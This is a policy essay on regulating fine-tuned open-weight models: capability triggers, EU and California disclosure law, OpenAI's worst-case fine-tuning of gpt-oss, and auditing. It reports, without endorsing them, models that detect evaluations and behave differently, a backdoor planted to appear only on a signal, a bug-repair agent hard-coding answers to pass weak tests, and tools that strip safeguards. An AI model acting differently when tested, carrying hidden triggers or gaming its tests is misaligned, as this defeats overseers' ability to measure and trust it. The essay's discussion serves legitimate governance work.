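The firm shouldn't run the test itself, because a developer who can see the test programs could train the model to fail on them. The regulator or an accredited laboratory could run it before the firm sells or publishes the model, and again after a major change such as new tools. No regulator can test every model, so a capability trigger also needs a simpler trigger for which models must be tested. Here that could be based on the training tasks, so anyone who rewards a model for breaking into software would have to book a test.

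The rules could require the firm only to file the result if it is below the limit. If the result is above the limit, the firm would have to register, protect the weights against theft, check who its customers are, and get the regulator's agreement before publishing the weights. It could keep checking hospitals' software in either case.

### Footholds in European law

The European Commission can already act on a model's abilities. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model can count as a systemic risk because the Commission decides that it does, even if its training took less than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. According to the EU AI Act's *Recital 111*, it must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those that the compute threshold captures. The EU AI Act's *Annex XIII*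 lists what it has to consider:

| Criterion | The firm's model |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Modest |
| Quality or size of the data | Little added data, but carefully chosen |
| Training compute | Almost all from the original developer |
| Types of input and output | Text and code |
| Benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy and access to tools | Strong at hacking, ordinary at everything else |
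| Reach in the EU market, presumed high at 10,000 registered business users | A few dozen hospitals |
| Number of registered end-users | A few hundred |

Only the test results clearly favour designation. The EU AI Act uses the most advanced models as its standard, and it is unclear whether a model that matches them only at breaking into software would qualify. The Commission could clarify this, because Article 52 lets it specify and update the criteria by delegated act. A designated firm would have to wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment, and it would need new reasons.

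The test for when a modifier becomes a provider could cover the firm, because the one-third compute line is only an indicator of a significant change and the firm's training greatly changed one capability. If it did, and the original model already presented systemic risk, the firm would take on the systemic-risk duties without any designation.

Officials would still need a way to measure the change. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, discusses two approaches. An assessor can directly compare the two versions' abilities or their answers to individual questions, or can use indirect measures such as the compute and data used in the modification. Comparing individual answers matters when gains and losses cancel out. If the firm's model solves 20 more security problems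 but gets 20 more history questions wrong, its total score stays the same. The European Commission (2025) says the study is one of six that informed the guidelines, so officials presumably knew of the direct approach when they chose compute as the indicator.

The United States has acted on capability without publishing a test. In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. Developers can't prepare for a limit they don't know. If an agency published its own definition, a developer could challenge it in court, and American judges no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* discusses this change. Congress would be wise to name the ability in the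 statute and let the agency choose the tests. China's proposed top-ten test is also based on results, but it doesn't measure danger.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled person could make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b. Developers of other open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that refusal rates are a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do after modifying the model.

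OpenAI's staff imagined an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. To play this role, they trained versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They compared these versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and in biology also with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

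Overall, the modified versions remained less capable than o3, which was below the level OpenAI calls "High". In biology, that level means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The modified model was generally the most capable open model in biology, but often by a small margin. On most tests, another open model already scored about as well as the version OpenAI planned to release. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little measurable difference. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and agreed that the model had not reached High in either area.

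This is better evidence than a refusal rate, but "worst case" here means the worst that OpenAI's staff could produce. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and their tools simple, so a better-prepared attacker might do more. Most of the cybersecurity failures came from general weaknesses at agent work, such as poor time management. Better general training could fix these weaknesses, which might make the model better at hacking even if no one trained it to hack.

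The comparison with other open models has a different bias. OpenAI did not modify those models the way it modified gpt-oss, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could already get from them and overestimated what gpt-oss added.

Part of the gain in biology came from the modified model answering questions that the original refused. A regulator who used the original, with its refusals, as the baseline would therefore count removed safeguards as new ability. That may be acceptable for a rule about dangerous models, but a fair test of what training added would compare two versions that both try to answer.

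### Testing modification before releasing weights

The gpt-oss study suggests a way to spare small modifiers most testing. Before releasing the weights, while it could still withhold them, the original developer would test how much capability a reasonable range of modifications could add. This expensive work would be done once, by a developer that usually has more money and expertise than the people who will modify the model. If even a well-funded effort left the model far below the limit, a regulator could exempt ordinary modifiers from testing.

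Such a finding would need an expiry date, because the weights stay the same while training methods improve. If the best modified version scores s, the limit is T and better methods add g points a year, the finding lasts for

years = (T − s) / g

A model that scores 30% and gains 4 points a year would reach a limit of 40% in two and a half years. Nobody knows the yearly gain in advance, so the developer would have to repeat the test with newer methods. If the model later exceeded the limit, the regulator could end the exemption and warn defenders.

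Thinking Machines, an American company, tested modified versions of its open-weight model Inkling before releasing it in July 2026. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the company says it ran its own safety tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned the model to bring out its worst-case capabilities. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) says the tests included versions with refusals suppressed but gives no scores for them, so readers can't check how close those versions came to any limit.

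A legal trigger would also have to specify what Thinking Machines' voluntary test for Inkling leaves open, which is what evidence should justify wider access and what change in capability should halt it. The company promises a more detailed framework. It judged Inkling mainly against other open models, though both it and Wallace and colleagues accept that this comparison isn't enough. A law could set an absolute limit instead.

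Meta released Muse Spark Open in October 2026. According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026), the company gave the model extra safety training because other people can modify open models, and said that it had passed release criteria based on Meta's own framework. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sets thresholds by how much a model would help someone carry out a catastrophic threat. This is a private capability trigger, in which the company chooses the limit, runs the tests and decides how to respond. The extra safety training is weak evidence that modified versions are safe, since a modifier can remove it, and Mint doesn't mention whether Meta tested any modified versions.

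### How tests can mislead

A worst-case test on the scale of OpenAI's would cost at least 900 times as much as the security firm's training run. A cheaper test is more likely to miss something, because a score depends on the effort behind it. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

P = 1 − 0.9ᵏ

Ten attempts raise the chance to 65%. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level security contests. They thought a well-funded group working on its own copy of some software might be able to make that many attempts, but that the number would probably deter a group trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. A regulator would have to set the number of attempts with a particular attacker in mind, and could defensibly reach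 different results for the same model depending on which attacker it chose.

Benchmarks also stop being useful when every model does well or every model fails. On StrongREJECT, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, all nine models listed in the Inkling card score between 98% and 99.8%. In OpenAI's study, every model scored zero on simulated networks unless it received hints, so the test couldn't distinguish a model that was nowhere near succeeding from one that failed at the last step. Regulators could give credit for partial progress and replace tests as models improve. But a score of 40% may not mean the same thing on a new test as on the old one, so regulators would need to run older models on each new test and reset the limit.

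Some models recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* states that the model showed the highest rate of this awareness that Apollo Research, an outside tester, had yet observed. By Meta's account, the problem is modest so far, since its own follow-up found an effect on behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them related to dangerous capabilities.

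A modifier who hides an ability would be harder to deal with. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that researchers at ProjectDiscovery gave an open model from Alibaba a hidden behaviour that appeared only after a particular signal. Someone could use a similar trick to keep a model's score below a legal limit. The article also covers guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA, which warn that no amount of testing shows what a model file is, "only how it behaves". A regulator would be more likely to find a hidden ability if it received the weights and could briefly fine-tune the model itself, instead of only sending it questions.

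None of this helps if the modifier never submits the model. The maker of one tool for removing safeguards told the Financial Times that people had used it to create more than 3,500 altered models, with 13 million downloads (*AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, The Irish Times, 2026).

### Narrower duties and checks by services

Capability-based triggers could make testing expensive. If each test cost $10,000 and even 1% of the more than 900,000 models on Hugging Face needed one, the total would be more than $90 million. Supporters can answer this objection by limiting the testing duty to a few hazardous domains, such as biological weapons and offensive hacking, which would exempt nearly all developers. A public laboratory could also test small firms' models for free.

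Deciding which models to test would still be difficult. CERRE notes that the intended purpose of general-purpose and agentic systems can be hard to discern, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training in science or security can produce harmful abilities as a by-product. A company that trained its model only to repair bugs might not expect to need a test. A regulator could ask such companies to run a short screening test, and require a full test only for models that score high.

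A safe harbour would protect a firm from penalties if it took specified steps. The security firm might qualify by booking a test, handing over its training records and keeping its model within the range that the original developer tested. If the model later turned out to be more dangerous than the test showed, the firm would owe no fine. This would encourage honest firms to come forward, but a careless legislature could grant permanent immunity in return for a superficial test. The protection should therefore cover only past conduct and leave the regulator free to demand changes once it knows about the danger.

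Training services could do much of the checking. Thinking Machines sells a service, Tinker, that lets customers fine-tune a model with their own data while the company keeps the weights. The company says it can monitor use, maintain safeguards and revoke access. A service like this could notice that a customer was rewarding a model for break-ins, test the finished model and spread the cost of these checks over all its customers. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic discovered, partly because it oversees the system Claude runs on, that people were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in recommending hosted fine-tuning, but its point about control is sound.

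A service that refused every request about hacking would block defenders too, as Hugging Face's staff found when closed models wouldn't help them investigate an attack. Verifying customers' identities would serve the security firm better than banning the subject. Some customers, like the bank in the earlier example, would still want to keep their code on their own machines.

Websites that host models could ask anyone who uploads a modified model to name the original and describe the changes. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend cryptographic signatures, which let a recipient confirm that a file is the one its developer published. A host could pass signed, unmodified copies automatically and ask for a test result only when a modified model came from a listed domain. Signatures would reduce the number of models to examine, though they wouldn't show what a modified model can do.

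These checks would catch careless and commercial modifiers more often than criminals, who can train on their own machines and never upload the result.

### Rules for large companies

Regulating organisations instead of models, as Ord and Epoch AI suggest, would avoid the need to test models to decide who has duties. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers, not particular models or their uses. A legislature could identify these companies by how much they spend on AI research, for example. The companies would know in advance that the law applied to them, and they couldn't escape it by training a model to fail a test. Their duties could also cover how they protect unpublished training methods.

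Spending is a better measure than revenue for this purpose, because a young company may release a powerful open model before it has many customers. Both measures depend on company accounts, which auditors already know how to check. There is no similarly established way to check whether a model has met a capability trigger.

But any threshold meant for large companies would exempt the twelve-person firm, with its $1,100 training run, and the criminal group. Lowering the threshold far enough to include them would bring in most companies that do any AI work, and it would still not identify which of them had built something dangerous. Using size to judge danger is reasonable for new frontier models but not for modifications, because a small team that downloads open weights gets abilities that another company spent a great deal of money to create.

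Rules for large companies could still affect small modifiers indirectly. A law could require every large developer to test what capabilities modification might add before it releases weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The security firm would then start from a model whose developer had already examined the effects of similar training. If the firm instead chose weights from a small or foreign developer that the law did not cover, only a rule that applied to the firm itself would require a test.

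## Disclosure duties against restraint on hazardous know-how

A regulator who tests the security firm's model can learn what it does without learning how the firm trained it. Transparency laws therefore require developers to describe their training to officials, customers or the public. Advocates of restraint want developers to withhold some of this information, because a good account of how one firm trained a hacking agent could help someone else train another. How far these aims conflict depends on how much detail a law requires and who receives it.

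### What the EU requires

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to write one set of documents for officials, another for companies that build on the model, and a summary for the public.

The documents for officials are the most detailed. In the text the European Union (2024) agreed, Annex XI covers "training methodologies and techniques", the key design choices and the reasons for them, and what the developer designed the model to optimise for. The European Commission also lists the model's architecture, its training and testing data, and the computing power and energy used. For an agent, this information would describe much of the training recipe. The provider of a bug-repair agent would presumably have to explain that it rewarded attempts that passed hidden tests, but Annex XI doesn't require it to hand over the tests.

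The provider keeps these documents and gives them to the Commission's AI Office only on request, so most training recipes stay with their developers until an official has a reason to read them. National authorities have to ask through the AI Office. Article 78 of the Act then requires officials to keep what they receive confidential. The required detail varies with "the size and risk profile of the model", according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the annex, *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)*. Officials may therefore receive the most detail about the training methods that would do the most harm if leaked.

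Companies that build on a model learn much less about its training. The list in the European Commission's *Annex XII* includes the model's architecture, number of parameters, licence and maximum input size, and how it works with other software. It also covers the type and origin of the training data and how the developer selected it, but not training methods or rewards. A company that put the bug-repair agent into a product would know where the bug reports came from, but might never find out that the agent had learned to hard-code its answers because its tests were weak.

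The provider must publish a summary of its training content, using a template from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It is unclear how this applies to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns largely from text it wrote itself. A cautious provider would mention its training environments and recorded attempts, but a sentence saying that it used security tasks would be of little use to an attacker.

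Providers can use the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Its transparency chapter, which the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025, includes a form for recording information that officials and downstream companies may need. Signatories may have to keep this information useful as technology changes. As agent training grows, they could have to record more detail about environments and rewards. The Commission described these duties before the EU amended the Act in July 2026, so some details may have changed.

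### The open-source exemption

A provider that releases a model under a qualifying open-source licence doesn't have to write the documents for officials or downstream companies. In return, it must publish the weights and basic information about the model, though it can withhold the training code. It must still publish a summary of the training content. The licence must also allow use without monetisation, and models with systemic risk don't qualify for the exemption.

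The European Commission justifies the exemption partly by the transparency that open models already offer. That argument is reasonable for architecture, which anyone can inspect in an open model, but weak for training methods, because weights reveal little about how a developer produced them. By the earlier estimate, training R1-Zero took about a third of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. DeepSeek chose to publish its training method, but a developer that released a similar model today could publish the weights and tell the AI Office nothing about how it trained them.

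The exemption therefore never forces developers to publish a hazardous method, but it rewards them for publishing weights, which they cannot take back, and it removes officials' routine access to details of how the models were trained. Lawmakers could correct this by still requiring developers to document training when they train open models in a few hazardous domains, such as offensive hacking. Those developers would have some extra paperwork but would not have to reveal anything more to the public.

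### What California requires

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), barely addresses training methods. When a frontier developer releases a model, it must publish the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also publish a framework on how it identifies dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks and protects unreleased weights, along with summaries of its risk assessments. Neither document has to describe the training recipe, data or compute. According to an analysis for a California Assembly committee, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

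The law also lets developers redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. If a laboratory's risk assessment included a working set of break-in tasks, it could remove the tasks and state that it had done so. But the laboratory judges its own redactions, and the clause that makes it keep the full version doesn't specify who may inspect that version.

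Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from public-records requests.

A separate California law, AB 2013, requires more disclosure about training data. Since January 2026, developers have had to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets, covering 12 categories of information. According to Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect*, the law applies to models for public use, including fine-tuned ones. If the security firm trained its model on 300 vulnerable programs and then offered the model to the public, it would have to state who supplied or owned the programs, roughly how many there were, what type they were, when it collected them and whether it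 used synthetic data. The firm might be exempt, however, because the law excludes systems whose only purpose is to help ensure "security and integrity".

A criminal group that read the summary would learn that a few hundred tasks might be enough, and perhaps where to look for similar programs. It would still have to put those programs in containers and write a script that scored each break-in reliably. The summary would save the group some searching but little of the difficult work.

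The main objections to AB 2013 have been commercial. Mondaq's *California's GenAI Data Training Compliance Law AB 2013* reports that xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law forces companies to disclose proprietary datasets. Mondaq also points out that neither the statute nor any official guidance explains how much detail a developer can leave out to protect trade secrets. This vagueness troubles companies, but it also gives a cautious developer room to describe hazardous data in general terms.

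### What each audience receives

The table combines the EU's duties for general-purpose models with California's two laws. The entries under "regulator" come from the EU, because California's reports to officials concern risks and incidents, not training methods.

| Part | Public | Regulator | Downstream user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No duty to publish, but publication is a condition of the EU's open-source exemption | Architecture and number of parameters | Architecture and number of parameters |
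| Recipe | In California, a rough account of the datasets | Training methods, main design choices and reasons for them, compute | No duty to describe training methods |
| Environments | A general description, if they count as training data | A description as part of the training data or methods | Type and origin, if they count as training data |
| Reward code | Nothing | What the developer designed the model to optimise for, not the code | Nothing |
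| Recorded attempts | A general description as training data | A description as training data | Type, origin and method of selection |

None of these laws requires a developer to publish a usable collection of break-in tasks, the reward code for them or recorded attempts at them. A published risk assessment is more likely to reveal something useful to attackers. If a laboratory reports that its newest model is exceptionally good at breaking into hospital software, thieves learn which model's weights to steal. But hospitals need the same warning, and the laboratory can remove the details of the attacks before it publishes.

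Transparency law therefore conflicts with restraint less than it first appears to. The conflict would become serious if lawmakers made all advanced models meet something like the Open Source Initiative's definition, which requires the complete training code. It could also grow if customers and researchers came to expect responsible companies to publish everything.

### What companies disclose in practice

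*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is one attempt to set such a standard. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on the resources and methods that went into a model, 30 on the model itself, and 36 on its use. Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores or provide more information, which raised the average score by nearly 10 points.

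The final average was about 41 out of 100. On the 34 indicators about resources and methods, companies averaged only 9.2. The table gives the share of points that some of them earned on three groups of these indicators:

| Company | How it acquired data | Size, content and availability of data | Compute and energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% | 44% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% | 22% |
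| Alibaba | 17% | 20% | 11% |
| Google | 33% | 0% | 11% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% | 26% |

About half of the 13 companies disclosed the stages of training and the purpose of each. Only IBM released code that others could use to train and run its model, although five companies had published their models' weights. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* adds that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, one of those five open models.

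The average was 58 in 2024, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because 55 of the indicators were new and the researchers made others stricter. Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. The index covered each company's main model as of May 2025, so the scores predate most of the agent training that now worries people. No indicator deals specifically with environments or reward code.

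The pattern of disclosure looks more like commercial caution than concern about misuse. Only IBM and the company Writer disclosed what their models cost to build, and ten of the 13 companies gave no key information on environmental impact, though neither kind of information would help anyone train a hacking agent. Yet eight companies described how they protect their weights from theft, where secrecy is easier to defend. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from discussing data, and competition from discussing compute. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose far more and stay in business. But IBM put the cost of its model at only about $10 million, so it probably had less to lose from disclosure than a frontier laboratory.

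A company would lose very few points on this index by exercising restraint. By a rough count, a developer can earn six of the 100 indicators by providing data or code, or by describing data closely enough for others to rebuild it, so a developer that forfeited all six could still score 94.

One of those six does conflict with restraint. It gives a point for publishing the code and prompts that outsiders need to repeat a developer's risk evaluations. Only IBM earned that point. Repeating an evaluation of hacking ability requires vulnerable programs and a script that scores each break-in, and a criminal group could use both to train a model. The index could instead give the point to a developer that lets an independent laboratory repeat such evaluations in private.

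### Telling auditors more than the public

That change would be a small example of tiered disclosure, in which a developer gives full information to regulators or vetted auditors and a limited version to the public. California has gone furthest in planning such a system. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that check AI models against laws and standards. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors, whose duties begin in 2029, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that the governor also ordered state agencies that month to recommend how to require outside evaluators and independent checks of the frameworks that companies publish under SB 53.

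The agencies' report followed in November. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes a plan for independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Licensed auditors would have sufficient access to the models and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The recommendations aren't binding unless the legislature turns them into law.

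A finding can be unredacted without containing hazardous instructions. Suppose a laboratory has trained a model on 500 break-in tasks. It could tell the public that it used such tasks, roughly how many there were, how capable the model became and why it was withholding the tasks. An auditor could read the reward code and run the tasks on the laboratory's own computers, so nobody outside the laboratory would need a copy. The regulator would then get a report stating, for example, that the model had learned to cheat on 40 of the tasks and that the laboratory had corrected those tasks.

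### Leaks

Copies matter because each one is another chance for a leak. If each organisation that holds a copy has an independent 1% chance of losing it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak among n holders is

P = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each holder of a file independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 1% with one holder and about 18% with 20. The 1% is only an assumption, but the calculation supports inspecting files at the laboratory rather than sending them to every agency that might want them. The EU's practice of leaving documents with the provider until an official asks for them also limits the number of copies. A legal duty of confidentiality, such as the one in Article 78, makes officials more careful but doesn't stop a foreign intelligence service from breaking into their computers.

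On-site inspection protects environments and reward code better than a recipe, because an auditor can't memorise hundreds of programs but can easily remember that a laboratory doubled the length of attempts at a certain step. An auditor who works with several laboratories might pass such an idea on unintentionally. Giving auditors full access also undermines one of the best protections in RAND's report, dividing a method among teams so that few people know all of it. Different auditors could each inspect a different part, but they might all miss a fault that depends on two parts together.

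Record-keeping creates a similar tension. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep their records for at least ten years, which helps anyone who later checks whether an audit was careless. Any training methods in the records will mostly be worthless to a rival long before then. Break-in tasks could stay useful for longer, so an auditor would do better to record which tasks it ran and leave the tasks with the laboratory.

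### Expertise

A complete account of a training run is of little use to an official who can't interpret it. The people best able to recognise a poorly designed reward have usually trained agents themselves, and frontier laboratories pay them far more than a public agency could.

Software may not make up for this shortage yet. Wan and colleagues built an AI agent to find information that six companies had published and compared its results with their own. The agent did well at finding scattered facts about how people use models. On resources and methods, it missed relevant information on up to eight indicators per company and found information the researchers had missed on at most one. They think this is because finding such information usually requires reading a few long documents closely. The agent ran on a 2025 model, so newer ones may do better, but a regulator would still need someone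 able to check the results.

Independent auditors can pool expertise that a single agency lacks, but they depend on the companies they examine. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with laboratories. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports his remark and two proposed remedies. The state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of one that lost its independence or technical skill. Officials might also assign audits so that companies couldn't choose their own auditors. Both remedies are sensible, but assigning audits works only if there are enough competent auditors.

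Auditors also need access that companies have not always given. Jackson (2025) notes in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* that METR reported having only "limited access" in a 2024 evaluation. If a law promised "sufficient" access without defining it, auditors would have to negotiate with each laboratory. For agent training, lawmakers could specify that auditors get the reward code, a sample of the environments, the logs of the run and time on the laboratory's computers.

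### Secrecy for commercial ends

If hazardous information is exempt from publication, companies have a reason to label whatever they want to withhold as hazardous. A laboratory could cite public safety to hide that it had trained on a competitor's outputs or that its benchmark scores were inflated. SB 53 makes this easier by allowing redactions for trade secrets and for public safety under the same clause.

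An auditor who sees the full version could check whether each redaction fits the stated reason. The developer should have to show that each redacted passage concerns one of a few listed domains, and the permission to withhold it should expire unless renewed. Rivals seem to rediscover general training methods within months, so safety would rarely justify hiding one for more than a year. A developer could renew the permission for a collection of break-in tasks as long as nobody had published an equivalent. Developers could still withhold trade secrets on a separate ground, and the public could at least see how often each company did so.

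California's panel also wants to extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters. This would help because an engineer who wrote the reward code may know that a passage marked as dangerous is only embarrassing.

Even honest auditing wouldn't replace the outside scrutiny that public methods allow, which is another reason to keep the list of hazardous domains short.

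Tiered disclosure also wouldn't produce restraint by itself. A law can require a laboratory to tell auditors everything and still let it publish its break-in tasks. A university group that builds such tasks would usually have no duty under these laws to inform anyone. Governments would need separate rules for both cases, and a condition on public funding would reach only the university group.
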